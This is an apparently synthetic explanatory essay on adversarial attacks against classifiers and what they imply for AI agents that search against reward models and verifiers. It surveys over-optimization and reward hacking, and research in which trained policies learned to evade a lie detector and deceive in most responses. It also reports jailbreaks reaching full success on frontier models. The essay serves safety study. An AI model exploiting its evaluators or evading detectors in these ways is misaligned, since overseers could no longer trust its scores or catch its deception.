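# What adversarial attacks on classifiers imply for AI agents that search against learned evaluators

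## Attacks on classifiers and search against learned evaluators

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier (a neural network that takes pixel values and returns a label such as "tabby cat") labels a photograph correctly, but returns an absurd label after a change too faint for a person to notice. Random noise that faint hardly ever causes such an error, so a person or program usually has to search for a change that does.

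AI agents now often search too. On a hard problem, an agent may write fifty solutions, have a second model score each one, and return the solution with the highest score. The second model is a learned evaluator, meaning a trained model whose score decides which output the agent keeps. Like an image classifier, it learned from a finite set of examples and makes mistakes on some inputs. Whether searching against it finds those mistakes, as an attack on a classifier does, depends on how each kind of search works.

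### How attackers find adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest pixel change that would make a network give a correctly labelled image a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid brightness range. The exact smallest change is hard to find for a deep network, so they approximated it with a standard gradient-based optimiser. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and produced the wrong label.

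Most later work limits the size of the change in advance. The attacker may alter each pixel value by at most a small amount ε, and succeeds if any change within that limit flips the label. A common limit for small colour images is 8/255, or about 3%, of the brightness range. The limit is meant to ensure that the correct label stays the same. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel has changed by 3%, so a new label must be a mistake.

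Small random changes to an input have very little effect on a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and it misread 2% of the test digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised that to 2.2%. Searched changes of about the same size raised it to 100%, but only because the search on each digit ran until the network's label changed. Much heavier noise gives a better sense of the gap. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits are hardly readable to a person, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

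A gradient attack uses the model's own derivatives. During training, a program calculates how the error would change if each weight moved a little, then moves the weights so that the error falls. The attacker runs the same calculation on the pixels and changes them so that the error rises. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by a computer security researcher to alignment researchers, states the consequence: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Gradient attacks predate the work on deep image networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, used gradients to get malicious samples past several widely used kinds of classifier.

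Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, which an attacker may not have. A query attack needs only the model's outputs. *Square Attack* (2019) describes about the simplest version. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model, and keeps the change if the output moved the right way. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another square. The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) is more systematic. It draws one direction at a time from a fixed list, tries a step forward, and if that fails tries a step back. The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) instead queries the model at a set of nearby points, estimates the gradient from the outputs, and then proceeds as a gradient attack would.

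Some attackers have even less access. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes attackers who can read scores from those who see only the final decision, and from those who build a stand-in model, attack it, and use the result against the real one. Such attacks can transfer because different networks make many of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection. When they scaled up the changes they had found for one network to a size of 0.1, the other misread 43% of the altered digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

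### The linear case

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple model to explain why a change found by search has a much larger effect than a random change of the same size. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the explanation takes only a little arithmetic.

Suppose there are d inputs and every weight has the same size w, some positive and some negative. The attacker may move each input up or down by ε. Changing a single input can then shift the score by at most ε·w.

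If each input is raised or lowered at random, the shifts in the score mostly cancel. The sum of d independent steps of size ε·w, each equally likely to be up or down, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε·w·√d. If an attacker instead raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, all the shifts have the same sign and the score moves by ε·w·d. This is √d times the typical random shift. A common format for photographs is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 150,528 inputs and a ratio of about 388.

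Suppose the label changes only if the score moves by 50 times the typical random shift. Random noise will in practice never move the score that far, however many times it is drawn, but the aligned change does so with about an eighth of its budget. A model can therefore look very stable under noise while being very close to a mistake in the aligned direction.

The attacker can find the aligned signs from scores alone, without seeing the weights. The attacker records the score, raises the first input by ε, and queries the score again, keeping the change if the score rose and lowering that input instead if it fell. Repeating this for every input finds all the signs in about d queries. With 150,528 queries, this procedure raises the score by 388 typical shifts, while trying that many independent random patterns and keeping the best would raise it by only about four and a half. Changing one input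 at a time works better because each step builds on earlier gains, whereas each random pattern starts from scratch.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a more general version. For a linear classifier, a random change has to be about √d times as long as the shortest label-flipping change to flip the label, and the same holds for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between its labels curves only gently. (*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) treats further kinds of noise.) The 2016 paper also shows that if an attacker searches for the shortest change among only m randomly chosen directions, the factor is √(d/m). Even a badly restricted search can therefore be far more dangerous than noise. With 1% of the directions available, the shortest successful change is only ten times as long as the shortest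 one overall, which in a photograph may still be too faint to see.

### What the linear picture leaves out

Goodfellow and colleagues believed that the arithmetic explains real networks, because designers make networks nearly linear so that they train easily. As evidence, they showed that a single-step attack computed as if the network were linear works well. It changed a large image network's label for a photograph while altering each pixel by no more than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. They also found that training on noisy images gave little or no protection. A digit classifier misread 89.4% of attacked images without this training and 86.2% or 90.4% with it, depending on the type of noise.

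The linear explanation has not fully held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where networks bend along a given line through input space, and found more bending in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear account requires. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that attacks which take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time beat attacks that take one, although one step would already be optimal on a truly linear model. High dimension alone also does not make a linear model vulnerable. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructs classes of images on which linear classifiers are not vulnerable, and traces the vulnerability to boundaries that tilt until they lie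 close to the data.

Classifiers are also mostly, but not entirely, robust to random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that some random perturbations of most test images cause errors, even in models trained on noise. If so, noise and attacks may expose the same weakness. The errors would already exist, thinly spread around the images, and a search would find them faster than random sampling would.

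Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that they arise because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap a little. An attacker who slightly activates many features that overlap with a target feature can have a large total effect on it, much as many small pixel changes add up in the linear model. In toy networks, changing the amount of overlap changed how vulnerable the network was. In a real image network, they could only test the reverse, whether robust training changes the overlap, and they found signs that it goes with less overlap.

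Salvatore and colleagues estimated how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to a given label. They began with random noise, followed the gradient until the network was confident, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For networks with 150,528 inputs, the images spread over more than 130,000 dimensions, while natural images of a single concept spread over about 20. Across 18 networks, the ones with smaller high-confidence regions were harder to attack, but this is a correlation, and the causal argument rests on a toy model. Still, on this account, the inputs a model scores highly can vastly outnumber those that deserve a high score. This applies to learned evaluators more easily than the linear account does, because it doesn't depend on a starting image or a small change.

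### Learned evaluators

A developer who wants a model's outputs to be helpful, correct or well written usually cannot express that standard as a formula, and cannot pay people to read every output. So the developer trains another model to predict how people would judge each output.

The best-known kind of learned evaluator is the reward model. People compare pairs of outputs for the same request and pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives each output a score s, and training treats the chance that people prefer output A to output B as 1/(1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))). This chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices people made as likely as possible. It uses only the differences between scores, so a single score doesn't measure how good an output is in absolute terms.

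Where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, developers can train on correctness instead. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) distinguishes verifiers that score the final answer from verifiers that score each intermediate step. A verifier that scores steps is also called a process reward model. Its training labels come from people who mark each step, or from a program that finishes the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the answer is right. A related evaluator, the value function, predicts from an unfinished attempt how well the finished one will do. Some verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers often use a general language model as a judge, giving it the output and grading instructions, instead of training a special evaluator.

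All of these return a score, and the score stands in for something else, the true quality of the output by the standard that the evaluator was meant to capture. Training ties the two together on outputs like those in the training data. An overrated output is one whose score lies far above its true quality, and it is the counterpart of an adversarial example. (A calculator or a proof checker also tells an agent which answers to keep, but nobody trained it from examples, so it is not a learned evaluator.)

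### Forms of test-time search

Test-time search means generating and comparing candidates while solving a task, without changing any model's weights. In best-of-n, the simplest form, the agent generates n complete outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the agent keeps the one with the highest score. The agent and evaluator can be developed separately. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a verifier for medical reasoning that works with any text generator without changing the generator's weights. The agent's proposal distribution is the set of probabilities with which it generates outputs before any selection, and best-of-n draws all its candidates from this distribution.

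An agent can sample many solutions and return the most common answer without using an evaluator. This method, called self-consistency, can fail if most of the solutions share an error, but there is no score for the search to exploit. A mixed version first drops the candidates that a verifier rejects and then takes a vote among the rest.

Search can also score outputs before they are complete. In beam search over reasoning steps, the agent extends each of a few partial solutions by one step in several ways, scores the results, and keeps the best few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule: the log probability the language model assigns to the steps, plus a constant λ times the value function's estimate that they are on the right track. The larger λ is, the more the search favors steps the evaluator scores highly over steps the model would have been likely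 to write anyway. A refinement in *LATTS* (2025) generates a few more steps of each partial solution before scoring it. Tree search is more flexible still, since it can abandon a branch and return to an earlier one.

The evaluator has a harder task in these methods than in best-of-n, because partial solutions are harder to judge than complete ones. According to *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the step scores that beam search relies on often do not form one consistent objective. Agents still use such scores, and not only for mathematics. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists systems in which an evaluator scores an agent's individual actions, its calls to software tools, or the messages that several agents exchange.

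Iterative refinement works on one candidate instead of many. The model writes an answer, receives criticism and writes an improved version, repeatedly. The criticism may come from the model itself, a separate critic, or running the code. Evolutionary search refines many candidates at once. It keeps a population, produces variations on the highest-scoring candidates, scores the variations and discards the weakest. Square Attack is close to an evolutionary search with a population of one. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images directly against classifiers for tens of thousands of generations. People saw nothing recognizable in the resulting images, but networks labelled them with confidence.

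Test-time search can still improve true quality. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a small verifier picked among 128 candidate solutions to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and reached 53.3% accuracy, well ahead of the other verifiers in the comparison. The same verifier also helped when it guided revisions. Accuracy was measured against the known answers, so the gain was in true quality and not only in the verifier's score. Results for generated images are more mixed. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) ran the same beam search with eight different scorers. Search with any of them improved the images on all the measures compared with no search, but each scorer did best on its own measure. That pattern would be expected even if all eight scorers were excellent, so it doesn't prove that they overrated the images, but it does suggest that part of the gain from search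 is specific to the scorer used.

### Searching at test time and training on the score

A developer can also use the evaluator's score to train the model that writes the outputs, called the policy. The evaluator scores each output, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that test-time search is not training but closely resembles it, because both look through possible outputs for those with a high score.

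The first difference between test-time search and training is how often they query the evaluator. Best-of-n with n = 128 uses 128 scores per task. A training run that samples eight outputs for each of 512 requests, and repeats this for a thousand updates, uses about four million. The effects of the scores also accumulate in training, whereas an ordinary test-time search carries nothing over to the next task. If a phrasing earns an undeserved point in one task, training makes it slightly more common in all of them, and the next update starts from there.

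Best-of-n also limits how likely any particular output can become, while training does not. The chance that best-of-n returns a given output is at most n times the chance that the model would write it in a single draw. If an overrated output has a chance of one in a billion, then with 100 draws its chance is at most one in ten million, no matter how high the evaluator would score it. Training can make the same output common. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which is one way to restore a limit. Beam search, refinement and evolutionary search fall between best-of-n and training. They don't change the weights, but each round starts from what scored well in the previous one, so they can reach outputs that the model would almost never have written in one go. If a developer trains the model on the winners of many searches, the searches become part of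 training.

Many experiments on how evaluators fail come from training, where millions of updates against an evaluator can uncover real flaws that a search over fifty samples may never find. Conversely, if choosing the best of fifty samples does no harm, we still learn little about what training on the same scores would do.

### The two cases side by side

The table matches the parts of an attack on a classifier with the parts of a test-time search. Success is the hardest part to match. An image attack's perturbation budget is too small to change the correct label, so a program can count the failures. For free text, someone has to judge the true quality of each output separately. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning for language models, warns that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier image problems.

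| Part | Attack on an image classifier | Test-time search against a learned evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | The classifier, with fixed weights | The reward model, process reward model, value function or language-model judge; its weights stay fixed during a single search |
| Input | A correctly labelled image plus a change | A complete or partial output, together with the task it answers |
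| Allowed set | All changes of at most ε to that image | Any output that the agent's model can generate with a realistic number of attempts |
| Feedback | Derivatives in a gradient attack; scores or labels in a query attack; nothing in the case of random noise | Scores for whole candidates or for single steps; written criticism in iterative refinement |
| Success | A wrong label, although the correct label has not changed | An overrated output that wins the comparison, although its true quality is low |

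## The argument from analogy, premise by premise

Five premises lead from attacks on classifiers to a worry about AI agents:

1. Learned evaluators have overrated outputs.
2. Overrated outputs are rare under ordinary sampling, but a search that uses feedback can find them.
3. An agent's test-time search uses the evaluator's scores as feedback and keeps the outputs that score high.
4. Some overrated outputs lie within the agent's reach, meaning that its model can generate them in a realistic number of attempts.
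5. Nothing corrects the score before someone, or the agent itself, acts on the output.

If all five hold, then the stronger the search, the likelier it is that the chosen output is overrated.

All five premises have counterparts that hold for attacks on image classifiers. For an agent, each premise needs its own justification, because test-time search differs from an attack in ways that could make one of them false.

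### Where the analogy could fail

Premise 1, that a learned evaluator overrates some outputs, is the safest. An evaluator trained on a finite set of judgments would have to be roughly right about every possible text to overrate none of them. How many it overrates, and by how much, is still an open question.

The objection about gradients is to premise 2, that search finds what sampling misses. An agent that uses best-of-n, for example by writing fifty answers and keeping the one with the highest score, has no gradients to guide it. Query attacks work without access to gradients too, but they build each attempt on earlier improvements, and best-of-n doesn't. So premise 2 could be true of an evolutionary search and false of best-of-n against the same evaluator.

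The difference in search space matters for premise 4, that the agent can reach overrated outputs. Unlike an image attacker, an agent doesn't have to stay close to a starting input, but it can only return what its model has a realistic chance of writing. An evaluator might give its highest scores to gibberish, but this would do no harm in best-of-n if the agent's model never wrote any.

An attacker tries to make the classifier fail, while an agent is usually looking for a good answer. This difference in intent is relevant to premise 3, that the agent keeps whatever scores high. Picking the highest of fifty scores gives the same result whatever the purpose. But an agent that knew its evaluator's weaknesses might discount a suspicious score, and a designer could build an agent that doesn't look for the highest-scoring plan.

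Premise 5, that nothing corrects the score, fails if the evaluator changes or if something else checks its scores. A developer can retrain an evaluator on the outputs it overrated. One reply to the whole argument is that regular human feedback reduces the problem to how many judgments the developer must collect. But retraining only helps with later searches. A search already under way runs against a frozen evaluator, so its top-scoring output needs a separate check, such as running the code or asking a person.

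### FAR AI's version

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, makes a broader version of the argument. It distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. Helpers include reward models and tools that examine a model for hidden goals. Most plans for making advanced AI safe depend on helpers. The paper argues that these helpers are likely to be exploitable, and that a plan will fail if the main system exploits them.

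In their account, how likely this is depends on the main system's ability and its incentive. Ability covers computing power and knowledge of the helper. The main system might have only rough information about the kind of check to expect, or it might be able to query the helper or even read its weights. Incentive is strongest when the helper's output is what training increases. This incentive doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone, since the "adversary" may in practice be a fairly simple training algorithm, as the authors point out.

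They rated five approaches on both factors and called the ratings subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI systems help people judge work that is hard to judge unaided | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning: the main system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
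| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification: a model trained by imitation consults copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing or inspection of a model's internals | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation learning rates well because training rewards matching the demonstrations, so there is no score to inflate, but performance stops at around the human level. A system that consults copies of itself rates high on ability because it is well placed to know its own weak points, but it has reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail.

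Auditing tools give the main system no training signal and little chance to practise. The authors still see a risk, because a developer who has spent heavily on a system will probably respond to one failed check by adjusting the training and testing again, rather than discarding the system. Each round gives the main system another chance to pass without being any safer.

The table has no row for test-time search. On its two factors, best-of-n would rate high on incentive, because the score alone determines the winner, but low on ability, because the agent makes perhaps a few dozen queries and carries nothing over to the next task. FAR AI even mentioned picking the best of N samples from an imitation-trained model as a possible alternative to reinforcement learning. A long evolutionary search would rate higher on ability, because each round uses the scores from the previous one.

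### The evidence that helpers are exploitable

The main evidence in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* is that average performance had improved more than worst-case robustness. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing classifiers, the best model of the time labelled 91.0% of unaltered images correctly. A leading method with a mathematical guarantee against small changes had a guaranteed accuracy of 77.8%. This fell to 54.6% when the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people. That is lower than the 62% that AlexNet, an early deep network, reached on unaltered images in 2012.

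Such failures can persist even when a system is very good at its task. Researchers attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays at a superhuman level, by training an opponent with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Go should have been a hard case for the attack, since Go programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

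KataGo also searches against a learned evaluator, because it combines tree search with a neural network that evaluates positions. One adversarial opponent won 99% of games when KataGo didn't search, but lost when KataGo searched 32 positions. A later opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although 2,048 are enough for strongly superhuman play. Even a large amount of test-time search can therefore fail to correct an evaluator's mistakes.

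In these games, though, a separately trained opponent, not KataGo's own search, steered KataGo into the positions it misjudged. The result supports premises 1 and 2 for an adversary that can use a whole training run to find such positions. It leaves open whether an agent looking for good moves would find the same mistakes by itself.

The paper's most direct evidence about learned evaluators comes from training language models. Reward models gave high scores to gibberish even when developers updated them during training, so developers had to penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model. This confirms premise 1 for reward models, but again in a setting where the policy was trained against them.

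### What FAR AI's later work found

FAR AI has since tested parts of the argument, with mixed results. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked text classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters by searching for a short addition to each input. Two of the tasks came from people's comparisons of AI responses, so those classifiers closely resemble reward models, though they were correct on only about 60% to 70% of unaltered examples. Attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computing power, with no sudden threshold.

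On several tasks, five rounds of training the classifiers on attacked examples cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But at every model size studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computing power. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. They studied attacks on given inputs, with no agent searching for a good answer, so their results mainly inform premise 2.

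A second experiment, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), gave simulated labellers a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activations. If the detector flagged a response, a careful labeller judged it and usually rejected it if it was a lie. Otherwise, a cheap labeller judged it and preferred the lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A reward model learned from these choices, and a policy was then trained on its scores. The policy could score well by being honest, but it could score even better by telling lies that the detector missed.

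In some settings the policy learned to evade the detector and was deceptive in more than 85% of its responses. In others it became honest, because the detector caught enough of the lies or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough. A training method that learns from fixed pairs of responses, without generating new ones, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. These factors fit the argument well. A better detector leaves fewer overrated outputs (premise 1), while less exploration and a stronger drift penalty keep the policy from reaching them (premise 4).

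Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the training with models of up to 405 billion parameters. A larger model makes lies easier to detect but may also be better at exploiting what the detector misses, so the net effect of size was hard to predict. With detectors set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. This counts against the view that more capable systems always exploit their evaluators more. However, the researchers held drift from the reference model constant across sizes, so they didn't test whether a larger model would find more of the detector's mistakes under greater optimization pressure.

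Even the 14% is high for such an accurate detector. If the detector had still caught 99% of the trained model's lies, at most 1% of responses could have been undetected lies. The gap between 1% and 14% suggests that training shifted the model toward lies the detector missed, as premise 2 predicts. Part of the gap may instead be measurement error, because a language model labeled which responses were deceptive, and in the earlier experiment its labels matched human labels only 91% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a detector trained on a different kind of data could raise too many false alarms to be practical.

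Adam Gleave, FAR AI's co-founder, for years expected attackers to win. In November 2025, he reported that attacks designed to work across many harmful requests reached a 100% success rate on frontier models within a week of testing (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*). In a 2026 interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*), he said he now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, which is stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. An attacker there has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing, which is much harder than making a classifier mislabel an image.

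That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to learned evaluators. An overrated output may need to win only one comparison, which is closer to the image case. Gleave made no claim about reward models, and in the same interview he still considered reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, a current problem. He favored running experiments to find how much reinforcement learning it takes to cause reward hacking, then using safely less than that.

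### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept the argument may mean different things by its conclusion. The weak version is that an agent choosing by an imperfect score does worse than it would by choosing on true quality. This requires only ordinary scoring errors among the candidates (a mild form of premises 1 and 4), selection by score (premise 3) and no later correction (premise 5). It doesn't require premise 2, because the search doesn't have to find a rare mistake. Even if the weak version is true, search can be well worth doing, since a flawed evaluator can still pick much better answers than chance.

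The middle version is that, past some point, more search lowers true quality while the score keeps rising. This requires all five premises and a condition they don't state. The overrated outputs must score higher than the good ones, not just higher than they deserve.

Suppose that one draw in ten is a good answer with a score of 8, one in a thousand is a worthless answer with a score of 10, and the rest are poor answers that score below 8. Best-of-n returns a good answer 10% of the time with one draw, about 65% with ten and about 90% with a hundred. With a thousand draws, this falls to 37% because a worthless answer has probably turned up. If the worthless answers scored 7, extra draws would never hurt. If they still scored 10 but came up once in a billion draws, the harm would begin only after far more draws than an agent could make, unless the search used feedback to reach them sooner.

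The strong version of the argument is that no learned evaluator stays reliable when a capable agent searches against it. This requires the premises to hold for every evaluator, including those trained against attacks, and for every sufficiently capable agent. It also requires every practical check to fail, since a reliable check would catch the overrated output before it did damage. The long record of broken defenses for image classifiers makes the strong version plausible, but the trend with model size that Howe and colleagues found is evidence against it.

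FAR AI's 2023 paper *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator could meet that standard and still overrate some outputs.

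## When choosing the highest score disappoints and when it does harm

The weak and middle versions of the argument call for different responses, though people often conflate them because the evaluator overrates the winner in both. If the winner is merely worse than its score suggests, the agent should keep searching but trust the scores a little less. If a longer search returns worse outputs than a shorter one, the agent should stop searching or stop choosing the output with the highest score.

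### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse*, a decision analysis paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), explains why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint. Suppose a manager estimates what several projects are worth and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen project will tend to be worth less than its estimate, because a project is more likely to come out on top if its estimate is too high. Economists call a version of this in auctions the winner's curse, since the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), compares best-of-n to the winner's curse, with the top score in place of the winning bid.

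If scores and true quality both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean score, but the output with that score is on average only 0.88 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. With 1,000 outputs, these averages rise to 3.24 for the top score and 1.62 for true quality.

Quality is on average half the score here because the correlation between them is one half. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove the rule for any correlation and any number of draws in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. An output's quality splits into a part proportional to its score and a remainder unrelated to it. Choosing by score selects only for the first part, and the remainder averages zero.

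The shortfall therefore grows with more search, from 0.88 to 1.62, but so does the quality. A poor evaluator mainly costs computing. At a correlation of 0.5, an agent needs roughly 3,000 draws to reach the quality that a perfect evaluator would deliver with 16. (A simpler formula in the same paper, n^(1/ρ²) for a correlation of ρ, gives 65,536. It holds only for very large n, and Reddy and Karmakar found that it overstates the cost by up to 24 times at this correlation.)

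The standard remedy is to shrink every score toward the average. If the evaluator is equally noisy on all candidates, this changes how good the agent should expect its chosen output to be, but not which output it should choose. If the evaluator is noisier on some candidates, such as unusual ones, their scores need to shrink more, and a different output may then have the highest score.

### When more search lowers true quality

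Suppose the same evaluator has a flaw that gives one output in 1,000 a score of 10 although its true quality is −2, and everything else stays the same. An ordinary output almost never scores 10, so a misscored one is chosen whenever it is among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

| Draws | Top score, no flaw | True quality, no flaw | Top score, with flaw | True quality, with flaw |
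|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.90 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 3.22 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 7.51 | −0.67 |

With the flaw, quality peaks at about 60 draws, where it averages 0.98. It drops below zero between 500 and 600 draws, and from then on the agent would do better to return its first attempt. The score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress. Researchers call it over-optimization when quality falls while the score keeps rising.

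The flaw is also hard to find in advance. It lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.50 to 0.46. A developer who checks the evaluator on 500 random outputs has a 61% chance of seeing none that trigger the flaw, while a search that draws 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of drawing at least one that does.

### Why the shape of the error matters

The effect of more search depends on the errors among the very highest scores, which are hard to infer from average accuracy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out this relationship in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as true quality plus an error, and distinguish light-tailed errors, such as those on a bell curve, from heavy-tailed ones. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls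 more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so huge values stay possible.

Suppose that an output's score is its quality plus an error, that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that an agent keeps only outputs scoring above 10. If the error follows the same bell curve, an output is most likely to reach 10 with about 5 from each, which means high quality and a large error. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 outputs, while quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Nearly every output that scores above 10 then has ordinary quality and a very large error.

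Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the errors are independent of quality, the effect of raising the cut-off indefinitely depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the agent's kept outputs rises without bound. With heavy-tailed errors, expected quality returns to the average of unselected outputs. Training with a penalty for drifting from the original model can fail in a similar way. A policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score by very rarely producing an output with an extreme score, and the penalty stays close to zero because this hardly changes the policy's overall probabilities.

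Independent heavy-tailed errors can thus eliminate the gains from search, but they don't reduce quality below what it would be without search. Search lowers quality only when the largest errors fall on outputs that are worse than average. In the worked example, quality fell to −0.67 because the overrated outputs were also bad.

Errors are hard to observe directly, so Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed, or at least consistent with light tails, on both random text and text from a chat model. They also ran a gradient attack on the larger reward model. The best text the attack found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text. The chat model had about an e^−1340 chance of writing that text, so no realistic number of draws would produce it.

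This is only partly reassuring, because the chat model experiment used 16,000 outputs, which reveal little about errors much rarer than one in 16,000. Also, light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge doesn't seem to be true in practice.

### Measurements

Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, reported over-optimization in a test-time search. They trained a verifier to judge solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and kept the solution with the highest score. Accuracy rose as they drew more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

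Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized against those models.

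To compare the two methods, they needed a measure of selection pressure, meaning how far a method moves the outputs from the proposal distribution. They used the KL divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the method makes it, and average this over the outputs the method returns. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the result is log n − (n−1)/n, which comes to 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true quality followed two formulas:

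- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The formula implies that best-of-n over-optimizes slowly. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times as many nats. If the peak comes at 32 draws (2.5 nats), the whole gain is lost only at about 60,000 draws (10 nats). In reinforcement learning, the gain is lost at about 7.4 times as many nats as the peak, but training reaches a given number of nats much faster. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas that of best-of-n grows only with the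 logarithm of n. KL divergences are also not directly comparable between the two methods, since training can change a policy in ways that affect neither score nor quality. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the score instead, the two curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimization. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same number of nats as one with 1.2 billion. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable agent necessarily exploits its evaluator faster, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

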